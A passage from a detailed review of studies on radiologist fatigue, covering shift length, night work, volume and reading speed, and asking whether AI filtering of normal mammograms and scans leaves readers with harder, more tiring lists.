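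Krupinski told Diagnostic Imaging that the difference was small, on the order of 4%. The area under the ROC curve did fall by about that much, but the number of wrongly ordered pairs rose by 29%. Because the area covers every decision threshold, a reader who only became stricter would keep the same score. The drop therefore points to weaker discrimination, whereas most of the drift within screening sessions looked like a change of threshold. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, d′, a measure of discrimination, fell from about 1.7 to 1.5.

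The follow-up with chest CT gave a more mixed result. In *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?* (Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues, 2012), 44 readers, half of them residents, looked for lung nodules in CT sequences that scrolled at a preset speed. According to Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, only the residents did worse after work, falling from 79% to 75%.

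The same readers also searched ten sequences that they could scroll through themselves, and they took no longer after work than before. Krupinski and colleagues suggest that actively controlling the display may counteract fatigue. This is still a guess, because they measured search time in the free-scrolling test and accuracy in the preset one.

Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe a third experiment from the same group, which found no effect. Twenty radiologists who had just worked eight hours read CT scans of patients with multiple injuries. For major fractures, their area under the curve was 0.945, against 0.944 for 20 matched readers who had not worked beforehand. Comparing different people is a weaker design than testing the same readers twice. Major fractures may also be obvious enough for a tired reader to see.

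Experience seems to limit the loss of accuracy. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that the loss in the bone experiment was also greater among residents, and that studies from the 1970s and 1980s had conflicting results on whether radiologists missed more lung nodules at the end of the day. An ordinary working day probably lowers residents' accuracy by a few points. The drop is smaller for experienced radiologists, and some experiments did not detect one.

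### After a night without sleep

A night shift lowered accuracy more. In *The Effects of Fatigue from Overnight Shifts on Radiology Search Patterns*, Hanna, Zygmont and colleagues (2018) tested five attending radiologists and seven residents twice on 20 bone X-rays, 15 of which had a subtle or moderate fracture. The sessions were at 4 pm, near the end of a nine-hour day shift, and at 8 am, after a nine-hour night shift.

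| | 4 pm, day shift | 8 am, after a night shift |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, all 12 readers | 0.926 | 0.806 |
| Attending radiologists | 0.957 | 0.863 |
| Residents | 0.903 | 0.765 |
| Fractures found (of 180) | 124 | 108 |
| False alarms (of 60 normal readings) | 4 | 7 |
| Seconds per case | 24.8 | 35.9 |
| Seconds until the first look at the fracture | 11.1 | 14.9 |

Eleven of the 12 readers did worse after the night shift. They found fewer fractures and raised more false alarms, and a change in the decision threshold alone cannot cause both. The comparison may understate the effect, since readers eight hours into a working day were already somewhat tired.

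They were also 45% slower. Eye tracking showed that after a night shift, readers' eyes stopped at more points on the image and took longer to reach the fracture. Despite the longer search, they spent less time on fractures that they looked at but failed to report (0.55 seconds, against 0.69 in the afternoon).

End-of-day tiredness may instead make radiologists faster. Hanna and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists read their last five CT scans of the colon 29% faster than their first five. They suggest that people are impatient at the end of a day and sleepy at the end of a night, but admit that their own readers may have taken longer because they knew they were being monitored. In a hospital with a queue of emergency patients, a sleepy radiologist might not get the extra 11 seconds per case, and Hanna and colleagues suspect that accuracy would then fall further.

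The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only 12 readers and 20 cases. One attending radiologist's score fell from 0.942 to 0.678, accounting for more than half of the decline in the attending group. Three quarters of the X-rays had a fracture, a much higher share than on most hospital lists.

### Error rates in the last hours of a shift

Many hospitals keep records that can be used to study accuracy on real patients. A resident writes a first report during the night, and a senior radiologist reviews it later. A major discrepancy is a difference between the report and the review that could affect the patient's care. It is an imperfect measure of error, since the reviewer can be wrong or overlook the same abnormality the resident did.

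Ruutiainen and colleagues, in *Increased Error Rates in Preliminary Reports Issued by Radiology Residents*, analysed 8,062 reports that residents at one American hospital wrote on 12-hour night shifts. Reviewers found 79 major discrepancies, a rate of 1.0%. The rate stayed between 0.7% and 1.0% in each two-hour block of the first ten hours (0.8% overall), then rose to 1.9% in the last two hours.

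Readers made 23 major discrepancies in the last two hours, compared with about ten expected at the earlier rate. Adjusting for the mix of exams and patients lowers the odds ratio from 2.4 to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.2), so that mix apparently explains some of the excess. Ruutiainen and colleagues could not tell whether the rest came from accumulated fatigue or from the body clock, because the final hours of a night shift always fall at the end of the night.

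The hospital then shortened these shifts to ten hours. *Reducing the Impact of Fatigue on Resident Major Discrepancy Rate* (Itri, Ruutiainen and Scanlon, 2011) reports that major discrepancies fell from 1.0% in the first half of 2010 to 0.5% in the second half. Removing the last two hours' exams from the earlier figures would only lower the overall rate to between 0.8% and 0.9%, so cutting those hours explains only part of the drop. Perhaps residents read better all night when they knew the shift would end sooner. But this was a before-and-after comparison with no control group, so a change in the residents, the reviewers or the patients could also have contributed.

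Fully trained radiologists make errors late in their shifts too. Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*, examined a year of work at a teleradiology practice, where radiologists read hospitals' scans remotely. Out of 2,922,377 exams, 4,294 had a major discrepancy, or about one in 680. These errors happened nine hours into the shift on average and peaked between 10 and 12 hours. If exams had arrived at a steady rate and the risk had stayed constant, errors in a 10-hour shift would have come five hours in on average. Only a large surge of exams late in the shift could produce the same pattern without any loss of accuracy.

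*Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments* (Patel, Pizzitola and colleagues, 2020) is the most careful comparison of day and night reading, but it covers only one type of exam. In the study, 32 fellows, who were radiologists training in a subspecialty after residency, read 10,090 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis outside regular hours. Attending radiologists reviewed every scan within ten hours. Errors that affected care occurred in 2.0% of the scans read by day and 3.0% of those read at night. Within night assignments, the rate was 2.5% in the first half and 3.7% in the second.

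Patient Safety Solutions' *The Off-Hours Effect in Radiology* (2020) adds that the fellows had at least 11 hours off before each assignment and that the work was less intense at night. The daytime error rate also rose, from 1.1% before noon to 2.6% afterwards, although the rise could be due to chance. The afternoon rate was about the same as in the first half of the night. Hours since the start of work may therefore matter as well as working at night, but the evidence is weak because there were only 44 daytime errors.

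| Comparison | Lower rate | Higher rate | Ratio | Extra errors per 1,000 exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruutiainen and colleagues: first ten hours v last two | 0.8% | 1.9% | 2.4 | 11 |
| Itri and colleagues: ten-hour shifts v 12-hour shifts | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0 | 5 |
| Patel and colleagues: day v night | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.5 | 10 |
| Patel and colleagues: first half of the night v second | 2.5% | 3.7% | 1.5 | 12 |

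A doubling of errors may be alarming for the patients affected, but even in the worst hours, reviewers agreed with at least 96% of the reports on everything that mattered for care.

Radiologists might also make mistakes at the end of a shift for reasons other than tiredness. Patient Safety Solutions points out that they may rush to finish dictations or prepare the handover, or may already be thinking about what they will do afterwards. With a ten-hour shift, that rush would still happen, only earlier. In the shortened shifts that Itri and colleagues studied, CT discrepancies still peaked modestly in the final two hours (1.7%, against 1.1% overall).

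Several nights in a row might be worse than one. Patient Safety Solutions cites research on shift workers outside medicine in which the risk of an incident was 36% higher on the fourth consecutive night than on the first. In the teleradiology practice, radiologists tended to have more major discrepancies after working more days in a row, but chance could explain the trend (p = 0.09).

### When the reviewer may be tired too

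Two studies of residents and other junior radiologists reached nearly opposite results. At the University Hospital Basel in Switzerland, Vosshenrich and colleagues measured how heavily senior radiologists edited 117,402 reports that residents had drafted. *Study Shows Fatigue Affects Quality of Radiology Resident Reporting*, from the Radiological Society of North America, explains that software compared each draft with the final report and scored their similarity as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both versions. A score of 1 means that the senior radiologist changed nothing.

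Similarity declined during day and weekend shifts, most steeply on Fridays, when it fell from 0.85 at 8 am to 0.69 at 5 pm. It recovered temporarily after lunch and when a rested resident joined an overlapping shift, as one would expect if tiredness caused the decline.

However, RSNA notes that the researchers could not separate types of error, so the score can't be used to tell a missed tumour from a clumsy sentence. The correlation with working hours on day shifts was very strong (r = −0.93), but it is based on averages over thousands of reports. Individual reports varied widely at every hour, so nobody could tell from the hour whether a particular report was poor.

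In Shanghai, senior radiologists corrected junior radiologists' emergency reports less often as shifts went on. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed 8,338 reports by 14 junior radiologists in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*. Senior radiologists made corrections that could matter for care in 25.1% of daytime reports and 21.9% of night-time reports, a difference that could be due to chance. From the first half of a shift to the second, the rate fell from 28.9% to 22.2% on day shifts and from 22.9% to 19.1% on night shifts.

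Wu and colleagues offer several explanations for the lower correction rate at night. The junior radiologists read 20.2 reports an hour at night and 26.1 by day, so they had more time for each. They had at least 24 hours of rest before a night shift, and fewer people interrupted them at night. Lower volume cannot be the whole explanation, because in the first half of the shift the correction rate was six points lower at night even though the pace was almost the same (30.1 reports an hour at night and 30.3 by day).

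Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the senior radiologists, who reviewed reports during their own shifts, may have checked less thoroughly as they tired. If so, they would have missed some of the errors made by tired juniors, making the correction rate misleadingly low. This problem is less likely in Patel and colleagues' study because the attending radiologists who did the reviewing were not working through the same night. The rates also depend heavily on the definition of an error. Senior radiologists in Shanghai corrected almost a quarter of all reports, roughly 160 times the share with a major discrepancy in the teleradiology practice.

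Evidence from fracture X-rays is also mixed. In *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs*, Huhtanen and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in errors on evening or night shifts, although residents made somewhat more at night. They found that 18% of missed diagnoses occurred between 3 pm and 5 pm and attribute this cluster to fatigue. But that figure means little unless we know what share of the X-rays the radiologists read in those two hours.

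### Breast screening by time of day

Screening readers rarely work through the night, and the time of day seems to make much less difference to them. In *Does time of day influence cancer detection and recall rates in mammography?*, Stinton, Jenkinson and colleagues (2017) divided the screening records of 222,577 women in the English Midlands into three eight-hour periods. Recall was lowest for mammograms read between 5 pm and 1 am. Cancer detection was lowest between 1 am and 9 am, when most of the reading was probably done by people who started early.

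In their 2019 review, Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe what appears to be the same analysis, but report that women whose mammograms were read in the evening were 1.07 times more likely to be recalled. Cancer detection did not differ significantly by period. The two accounts give opposite directions for the recall effect, although Taylor-Phillips and Stinton worked on both. Whichever is right, the effect is small, about three women in 1,000 at a recall rate of 4%.

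Norwegian radiologists became less likely to flag exams as abnormal as the day went on. In the 2.9 million readings discussed earlier, false alarms fell from 4.5% of exams before lunch to 4.0% in the evening, while sensitivity gradually declined. The analysis by time of day did not account for an exam's position in its batch, so part of this change may be the same drift that occurs within batches.

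Some American radiologists showed the opposite trend. Allegretto reports in *Time of day may increase odds of DBT recalls* that, in a study of tomosynthesis led by Michael Bernstein, the odds of recall rose by 7% with each hour of the day. Compounded over eight hours, that would raise the odds by about 70%. RSNA (2022) adds that the increase was among less experienced radiologists, with no evidence of one among those with more than five years of experience. This might explain part of the contrast with Norway, where the typical reader had ten years of screening experience.

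Time of day may matter less when radiologists read fewer exams. AuntMinnie's *Could DBT help with caseload-related fatigue during pandemic?* reports on nearly 150,000 American screening exams. When volumes dropped during the COVID-19 pandemic, time of day had less influence on recalls and false alarms in tomosynthesis. This is one of the few results in which radiologists had less of the same kind of work without AI. But much else changed in hospitals at the time, including which women came for screening.

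### Does a busy shift raise the risk of each exam?

In the teleradiology records, the average shift had 68 exams, while the average shift with a major discrepancy had 119. This difference is very weak evidence about the risk per exam. A radiologist who reads 200 exams has about four times as many chances to make a mistake as one who reads 50, so busy shifts will be overrepresented among those with errors even if volume has no effect on accuracy. Hanna and colleagues and later reviewers nevertheless treat the difference as evidence of a link between volume and errors.

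The published figures are enough to estimate how large this effect should be. If every exam carries the same small risk, the expected number of exams in a shift with an error is

(mean² + standard deviation²) / mean = (67.6² + 60.2²) / 67.6 ≈ 121

The actual figure was 119, so the gap is almost exactly what one would expect if a radiologist were no more likely to misread an exam on a busy shift than on a quiet one. This removes what looked like the largest piece of evidence against high volume, though it doesn't prove that volume is harmless, because quiet and busy shifts may differ in other ways.

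A similar problem may affect *Effect of Work Hours, Caseload, Shift Type, and Experience* (Davenport, Ellis and colleagues, 2010), which covers 13,424 CT and other cross-sectional exams that residents interpreted while on call. More cases per hour were associated with more clinically significant discrepancies (odds ratio 1.6). Residents who stayed on call overnight after a day's work did worse than those on dedicated night shifts (odds ratio 1.5), yet their raw discrepancy rate was slightly lower (0.79% versus 0.85%).

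Adjusting for other factors does not explain the reversal, because even the unadjusted odds ratio was 1.2, which the rates per exam cannot produce. That ratio is closer to what you get by comparing the share of shifts with at least one discrepancy, which was 27% for overnight call and 22% for night shifts. Residents on overnight call read 41 exams per shife, against 28 on night shifts, so they had more chances to make one. The odds ratios are therefore probably weaker evidence about the risk per exam than they seem.

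Studies that start from individual exams avoid this problem. Medical Xpress (2023) describes one that matched each neuroradiology exam that had an error with two error-free exams of the same type, read by the same radiologist. The exams with errors tended to come from busier shifts and to have taken longer to read, most likely because they were difficult. AuntMinnie's headline, *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume*, presents the errors as the cause of the heavy volume, which is hard to believe.

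Attending neuroradiologists at a large American academic centre made 1.59 errors per 1,000 exams on shifts with up to 26 exams and 2.58 on busier shifts, based on records of 643 errors. This is better evidence that volume matters. The difference of about one error per 1,000 exams is probably somewhat too large, since the researchers chose 26 as the dividing line because it separated the two groups best.

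Ruutiainen and colleagues found no effect of volume on major discrepancies. Shifts averaged about 50 exams whether or not a report had a major discrepancy, and the adjusted odds ratio for each additional exam was 1.00. The effect of volume within a shift is therefore uncertain and may depend on how complicated the exams are and how much time the reader has for each.

Volume over a year is different because it also brings practice. In *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (Cornford, Cheung and colleagues, 2021), English readers with more cases per year recalled fewer women and found as many cancers. If higher volume produced this benefit, a department that uses filtering to reduce each reader's annual total could lose some of it.

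### Reading faster than usual

High volume could do harm by forcing people to hurry. To test this, Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies*, measured the normal reading speed of five attending radiologists. Each radiologist then read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at that speed and another 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed.

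The radiologists had a major miss in six of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and in 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at double speed. A difference this large would arise by chance about three times in 100. The study was a small pilot, and Sokolovskaya has called for a larger one with a case mix closer to ordinary work. The 10% rate at normal speed is already far above the error rates in hospital records, so the experiment is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

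In an earlier experiment, 14 radiologists reported 90 images in three batches, each at a different speed. They raised fewer false alarms when rushed, and nearly all managed in half their usual time, though they said they could not sustain that pace. Fewer false alarms together with more misses would suggest that hurried readers require more evidence before reporting an abnormality, but the two experiments used different readers and images.

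In everyday work, a short reading time does not reliably show that the reader hurried. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison of reports with and without discrepancies. CT reports took 25.8 minutes with a discrepancy and 25.0 minutes without one, and X-ray reports took 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. With only 27 CT exams and 30 X-rays, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. Radiologists also spend more time on difficult exams, the ones they are most likely to get wrong, which could hide any harm from hurrying. Only an experiment that assigns the reading speed can avoid this problem.

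Filtering could create pressure to hurry even while it reduces volume. In the German example from the first section, the average reading time rose from 51 to 67 seconds once the exams labelled normal were removed. If a manager still allowed an average of only 51 seconds, radiologists would have to read the remaining exams about 30% faster than before. That is a much smaller increase in speed than in Sokolovskaya's experiment, but it would apply all day.

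### Sicker patients and less experienced readers

Night and day shifts differ in how sick the patients are as well as in how tired the reader is. Patients who need a scan at 3 am are often sicker than those with a daytime appointment, and a sicker patient's scan has more abnormalities to miss. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton warn of this problem, citing British hospitals, where patients admitted at weekends die more often, largely because they are more severely ill.

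The mix of exams can strongly affect an error rate. In Ruutiainen and colleagues' data, about 2.2% of the CT and ultrasound reports had a major discrepancy, compared with 0.4% of the ordinary X-rays. If CT and ultrasound made up 30% of exams early in a shift and 60% later, the error rate would climb from 0.9% to 1.5% without anyone getting tired. Removing easy X-rays from a list would raise the error rate per remaining exam in the same way.

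Who reads the exams also changes at night. Hanna, Zygmont and colleagues note that residents and fellows do most of the evening and weekend reading at American academic hospitals, so comparing all of a hospital's night reports with all of its day reports would partly compare trainees with specialists. Patel and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing fellows with fellows on one type of scan, and found that 22 of the 32 fellows had a higher error rate at night. However, they couldn't ensure that the day and night patients were equally ill.

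Residents on weekend day shifts work in daylight for a moderate number of hours, yet in the study by Davenport and colleagues these shifts had the highest discrepancy rate, 1.4%, against roughly 0.8% for both kinds of night work. Lack of sleep is unlikely to explain the difference. Residents had more cases per hour on weekend days, and their patients may have been different.

A resident alone at night may also have to answer the phone. Yee reports in *Hold the phone* that one additional call in the hour before a resident's preliminary report raised the chance of a significant error by 12%. Filtering exams with AI would not reduce these calls.

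Having night scans read by radiologists in a time zone where it is daytime could separate the effect of the patients' condition from that of the reader's body clock. Patient Safety Solutions describes a small American hospital that sent its night scans to radiologists in Israel, where it was daytime. Comparing their errors with those of local radiologists reading the same hospital's scans overnight would keep the patients the same, although the two groups might differ in skill.

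For filtering, the most important question is whether late hours lower accuracy more on difficult exams than on easy ones. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Daytime, evening, and overnight*, using 5.9 million exams from an American teleradiology company, whose radiologists had all trained in a subspecialty. They divided the exams into common and advanced types.

| Type of exam | Day | Evening | Overnight |
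|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.14% |
| Advanced | 0.15% | 0.20% | 0.23% |

The figures are the percentages of exams with a major discrepancy. Compared with daytime reading, overnight reading added about eight major discrepancies per 10,000 advanced exams but only one per 10,000 common exams. Zhou and colleagues also report 43% fewer major discrepancies by day than overnight for the common exams. This is hard to reconcile with the raw rates of 0.13% and 0.14%, which are the safer guide.

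The exams that AI declines to clear may include common X-rays that are very hard to interpret, and may leave out advanced scans that are plainly normal. But if the pattern for advanced exams carries over, a filtered list would contain more of the exams that are read less accurately at night, and the average error rate would rise more on a night list than on a day list. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping advanced exams for the daytime where possible. Filtering might make that easier by freeing some daytime hours for exams that can wait until morning, but a patient with a suspected bleed in the brain needs a reading straight away.

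## Are the remaining exams harder for people, and do hard exams tire them sooner?

The overnight error rates were compared between common and advanced types of exam, whereas AI filtering divides exams of a single type. It removes the exams that are easy for software, which may not be the ones that are easy for people. If a mammogram that the software can't classify usually looks plainly normal to a radiologist, a list of such exams would be no more tiring than an ordinary one.

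### Do software and radiologists struggle with the same exams?

A Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom ran software on 41,469 screening mammograms taken in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018, according to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). For each exam, the software calculated a probability of cancer and the uncertainty of that estimate. In a simulated workflow, the software decided alone on the 38% of exams with low uncertainty, and two radiologists read the other 62%. The radiologists' decisions came from the original screening, so the radiologists had worked from ordinary lists without AI.

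The software's area under the curve was 0.96 on the certain exams and 0.87 on the uncertain ones. Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, quotes Verboom as saying that radiologists also made more mistakes on the uncertain exams, though the overlap was partial. Dense breast tissue is a plausible reason, because it can hide a tumour from both software and people. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that dense breasts were more common among the uncertain exams, but tumour size and cancer type did not clearly differ.

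Verboom did not say how many more mistakes the radiologists made, and the published figures conflict. RSNA's press release lists a sensitivity of 88.9% for double reading on the certain exams. If double reading found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 exams overall, as RSNA also reported, its sensitivity on the uncertain exams was only about 64%. But RSNA also reported 332 cancers found by screening and 34 that appeared between rounds. With those counts, sensitivity on the uncertain exams would be about 92%, higher than on the certain exams.

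A German simulation, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022), gives firmer evidence. It applied a similar system to exams that radiologists had already read without AI. If the software cleared an exam, the simulation counted it as normal whatever the radiologist had decided, which cancelled any false alarm. The gain in specificity from clearing one more slice of exams therefore shows how often radiologists had raised false alarms in that slice. The table gives the result for 82,851 exams from two screening sites.

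| Slice of exams, ranked from least to most suspicious by the software | Healthy women whom radiologists had flagged |
|---|---|
| 45% to 53% | about 5% |
| 53% to 63% | about 6% |
| 63% to 74% | about 8% |

These differences are calculated from rounded figures, so each could be off by about a percentage point. Still, radiologists raised more false alarms on exams the software scored as more suspicious. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* found the same tendency: the 53% of mammograms that software gave low scores accounted for only 28% of the radiologists' false alarms. Per exam, false alarms were almost three times as common among the remaining 47%.

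Radiologists also spend longer on the remaining exams. In the German PRAIM study, the median reading time was 16 seconds for mammograms the software labelled normal and 30 seconds for those it left unclassified. Part of this gap probably arises because radiologists read faster when they see a normal label. In a tomosynthesis reader study, *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, AI support shortened reading by 11% overall, but by about 30% on the exams with the lowest AI scores. If the normal label also shortened reading by 30% in PRAIM, radiologists would have needed about 23 seconds for those exams without it, and the gap would be about half as large.

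The remaining mammograms seem to be harder for people on average, but many are still fairly easy. Even in the last row of the table, radiologists correctly cleared about 92% of the healthy women, and 30 seconds is not long to spend on an exam.

### Subtle findings, many findings and many images

An exam can be demanding because its findings are subtle, as when a reader has to judge whether a faint distortion in dense breast tissue warrants a recall. It can also be demanding because it has many findings. The injuries on a CT scan after a car crash may all be easy to see, but the radiologist has to describe each one and keep searching after the first. Other exams are demanding because they have many images. Even a normal tomosynthesis exam can require a search through hundreds of slices.

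Filtering screening mammograms mainly raises the share of remaining exams with subtle findings. The number of images per exam hardly changes, because a standard mammogram has four views whether or not the software can clear it. In hospital imaging, where one patient may have several diseases, filtering would also raise the share of exams with many findings.

The software removes only exams that are very likely normal, so obviously abnormal exams, many of them easy to judge, stay on the list along with the difficult ones. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* covers 487,118 Norwegian screening exams, each read independently by two radiologists. Both radiologists had flagged the exam in 77% of the 3,024 screen-detected cancers. Agreement is an imperfect sign of an easy case, since both radiologists may hesitate for a long time before reaching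 the same answer, but a large share of these cancers must have been conspicuous.

In breast screening, though, obvious cancers are too rare to give readers much relief. The German example from the first section left 43 mammograms, one of them with cancer. A reader would see perhaps three obvious cancers in 170 exams. Obvious abnormalities could give much more relief on a hospital list where half of the chest X-rays are abnormal. A large collection of fluid around a lung, for example, is easy to spot, although the radiologist still has to write a longer report than for a normal exam.

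The "safety net" exams in PRAIM had a median reading time of 99 seconds, but they shouldn't be confused with obvious cancers. In the similar system that Leibig and colleagues describe, the software warns of a suspicious exam only if the radiologist has not already flagged it. If PRAIM worked the same way, the 99 seconds include a second look at exams on which the software and the radiologist disagreed.

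Besides filtering out normal exams, the software in the Dutch simulation recalled women by itself when it predicted cancer with high confidence, which accounted for 19% of all recalls. The radiologists' list therefore lost many of its easy abnormal exams as well as the easy normal ones. The cancer rate among the remaining exams was 8.6 per 1,000, slightly below the 9.8 per 1,000 among the exams the software handled alone. Leibig and colleagues also report that cancer was about as common among the exams left to radiologists as in the whole population.

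So a list can become harder without containing more cancer. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton predicted in 2019 that fatigue would lower sensitivity and higher prevalence would raise it. With this kind of software, readers would get the harder exams without the higher prevalence that was expected to offset their fatigue.

### CT scans of the colon

If hard exams tire people sooner, performance should decline faster in more demanding types of reading. A good test case is CT colonography, a scan of the large bowel in which the radiologist scrolls or "flies" through the colon looking for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Computed tomographic colonography*, Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019) analysed 5,191 scans that seven experienced radiologists read at two British hospitals. The scans came from ordinary lists, and the radiologists reported 83% of them as free of cancer and of polyps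 of 6 mm or more.

On the first colon scan of a radiologist's day, 21.7% of patients appeared to have such a polyp or cancer, and further tests confirmed one in 12.3%. From the fifth scan onwards, these rates were 13.7% and 7.6%. Obaro and colleagues describe this as a roughly 40% decline in detection.

The change in any one radiologist was probably smaller. The busiest of the seven read 2,056 scans and had one of the lowest rates of confirmed polyps (8.4%), while the one with the highest rate (16.3%) read only 338. If the busy radiologists did most of the fifth and later scans, the average would fall even if nobody's performance changed during the day. In the statistical model, which allows for differences between radiologists, the estimated odds of finding a confirmed polyp fell by 7% with each successive scan. By the fifth scan, the odds would be 25% lower, and the share of patients found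 to have a confirmed polyp would fall from 12.3% to about 9.5%.

It is also unclear whether the radiologists missed more polyps or had fewer to find. The study counted only polyps that radiologists reported and later tests confirmed, so it can't measure the radiologists' sensitivity. About 90% of the reported polyps that doctors checked were real, no matter how many scans the radiologist had already read. If radiologists had only become stricter about what they reported, this share should have risen, although it had little room to rise. A less thorough search could explain the data, but so could a lower share of patients with polyps later in the day.

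That could have happened if radiologists moved urgent scans to the front of the queue. Obaro and colleagues reply that both hospitals normally read scans in date order, and that such a bias would be unlikely to produce the same gradual decline at two centres with different workflows. Fatigue is therefore the more likely explanation, but the study doesn't establish it.

Hurrying explains at most part of the decline. At one hospital the average time per scan fell from 19.9 minutes for the first scan to 16.4 minutes from the fifth onwards, while at the other it didn't change. Slower radiologists found somewhat more polyps, but a comparison of seven people is weak evidence of what would happen if a fast one slowed down. The researchers also had to infer reading times from the gaps between signed reports.

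The count included only colon scans, so a radiologist's fifth scan could have come after a morning of other work or after lunch. The decline may reflect the length of the whole day as much as the effort of reading colon scans.

### Tomosynthesis and flat mammography

Tomosynthesis and flat mammography can be compared more closely, because the readers, patients and disease are much the same. Partridge, Darker and colleagues (2024), in *How long does it take to read a mammogram?*, timed 48 readers in PROSPECTS, a randomised trial in the British screening programme. The readers took a mean of 2.09 minutes per tomosynthesis exam and 0.98 minutes per flat mammography exam. Tomosynthesis took less time in Norwegian and German trials than in PROSPECTS, but still 1.7 to 2 times as long as flat mammography.

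An exam that takes longer to read is not necessarily more tiring per hour of work. In two hours, a reader would get through about 57 tomosynthesis exams or 122 two-dimensional ones, and might be equally tired after either. To show that tomosynthesis is more tiring, a study has to compare readers' fatigue after the same amount of time on each.

The blink experiment by Chen and colleagues used only tomosynthesis exams, from an enriched test set, so it did not include that comparison. Reading sessions averaged 112 minutes and ranged from 36 minutes to just over three hours. Readers' blinks grew longer, but the researchers saw no significant increase in eye closures of more than half a second, which they class as microsleeps. The readers were apparently getting tired but not falling asleep.

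Accuracy did not change significantly, but this is weak reassurance. The confidence interval for the change over 40 cases runs from a drop of more than 40% in the odds of a correct answer to a threefold increase. For a reader who began at 87% accuracy, that range includes a fall to about 80%. The readers also had unplanned rests, typically six minutes long, because the researchers stopped roughly every 40 minutes to move the eye-tracking files to another disk.

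The American study of recall by time of day compared tomosynthesis with standard mammograms on ordinary screening lists. RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* (2022) reports that among radiologists with up to five years of experience, the odds of recall in tomosynthesis rose by 11.5% with each hour of the day. Ana Lourenco, one of the researchers, notes that tomosynthesis produces hundreds of views, while a standard mammogram produces only four. One suggested explanation is that the extra images tire less experienced readers, who then recall more women to be safe.

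The difference between the two exam types is less clear than this suggests. Allegretto gives the odds ratios for both:

| Radiologists' experience | Tomosynthesis, per hour | Flat mammography, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five years or less | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| More than five years | 1.02 | 1.00 |

The researchers concluded that only the 1.12 showed a real increase. But 1.12 and 1.09 are close, and the fact that only one is statistically significant does not show that they differ. Over eight hours, the odds of recall would rise about 2.4-fold in tomosynthesis and twofold in flat mammography. The radiologist's experience made a bigger difference than the number of images, but the study included only nine radiologists in each group and did not assign the exams at random.

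Lourenco suggests that experienced radiologists recognise most patterns quickly and automatically, while newer ones need more effort because they have to reason more deliberately. The study did not test this, but the PROSPECTS reading times fit the idea. Readers with at least five years of tomosynthesis experience took 1.86 minutes per exam, compared with 2.37 for the others. In a separate analysis, Partridge and colleagues found that reading time fell from 2.15 to 1.78 minutes during readers' first nine months of screening with tomosynthesis. Perhaps a filtered list would tire a new reader much more than an experienced one, even if both had the same exams.

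### Comparing types of exam

Fast breast MRI is a shortened scan for screening. In Jones, Marshall and colleagues (2024), *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, 43 mammogram readers each read a test set of 125 of these scans, with a higher proportion of cancers than in ordinary screening, and learned the right answer after each one. Accuracy tended to be worse when they read more than 50 scans in a batch. But the readers chose their own batch sizes, and someone who rushes through a training exercise in one sitting may be less careful from the start.

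The table compares these sessions by number of exams and by total hours, which are estimated from the typical time per exam.

| Type of exam | Evidence | Time per exam | Length of reading | Change during reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat mammography, England | Ordinary lists | 36 seconds | 200 exams, 2 hours | No significant loss of cancers |
| Fast breast MRI | Test set | 56 to 78 seconds | 50 exams, about 1 hour | Accuracy tended to be worse in longer batches |
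| Tomosynthesis | Test set | 2.8 minutes | 40 exams, 1.9 hours | Longer blinks, no significant change in accuracy |
| CT colonography | Ordinary lists | 30 minutes | 5 scans, 2.5 hours | 25% lower odds of a confirmed polyp |

CT colonography looks far more tiring than mammography per exam, but the gap is much smaller per hour of reading, because five colon scans take at least as long as 200 mammograms. The colon scans still show the largest decline, which gives some support to the idea that demanding exams tire readers sooner.

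But these comparisons are between exam types, such as mammograms and colon scans, while filtering changes the mix of cases within one type. The comparisons mostly vary the number of images per exam, which filtering does not change. They provide little evidence about subtle findings, which are more common on a filtered screening list. The exam types also differ in the share of abnormal cases, the reader's training and the consequences of a miss, and any of these could affect how performance changes.

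The colon scan findings could even support filtering. Obaro and colleagues think radiologists tire partly because they search repetitively through mostly normal scans. Software that could safely clear many of those scans would spare radiologists half an hour of monotonous searching each time.

In 2D mammography, filtering also increases the average time per exam less than switching to tomosynthesis does. In the German example, average reading time rose by about a third once the exams labelled normal were removed, while in PROSPECTS tomosynthesis roughly doubled it. If tiredness depends mainly on the time per exam, filtering should add less fatigue than tomosynthesis does.

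The AITIC trial is one of the few studies in which AI actually filtered the radiologists' lists. According to cancer.fr, filtering reduced their workload by 62% in 2D mammography and 66% in tomosynthesis. Recall and cancer detection both rose in 2D mammography but remained stable in tomosynthesis. These results show no sign that filtering did more harm in tomosynthesis, where each exam has more images. However, the readers also had AI support, and recall is a poor proxy for fatigue.

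### Has anyone varied the mix of easy and hard cases?

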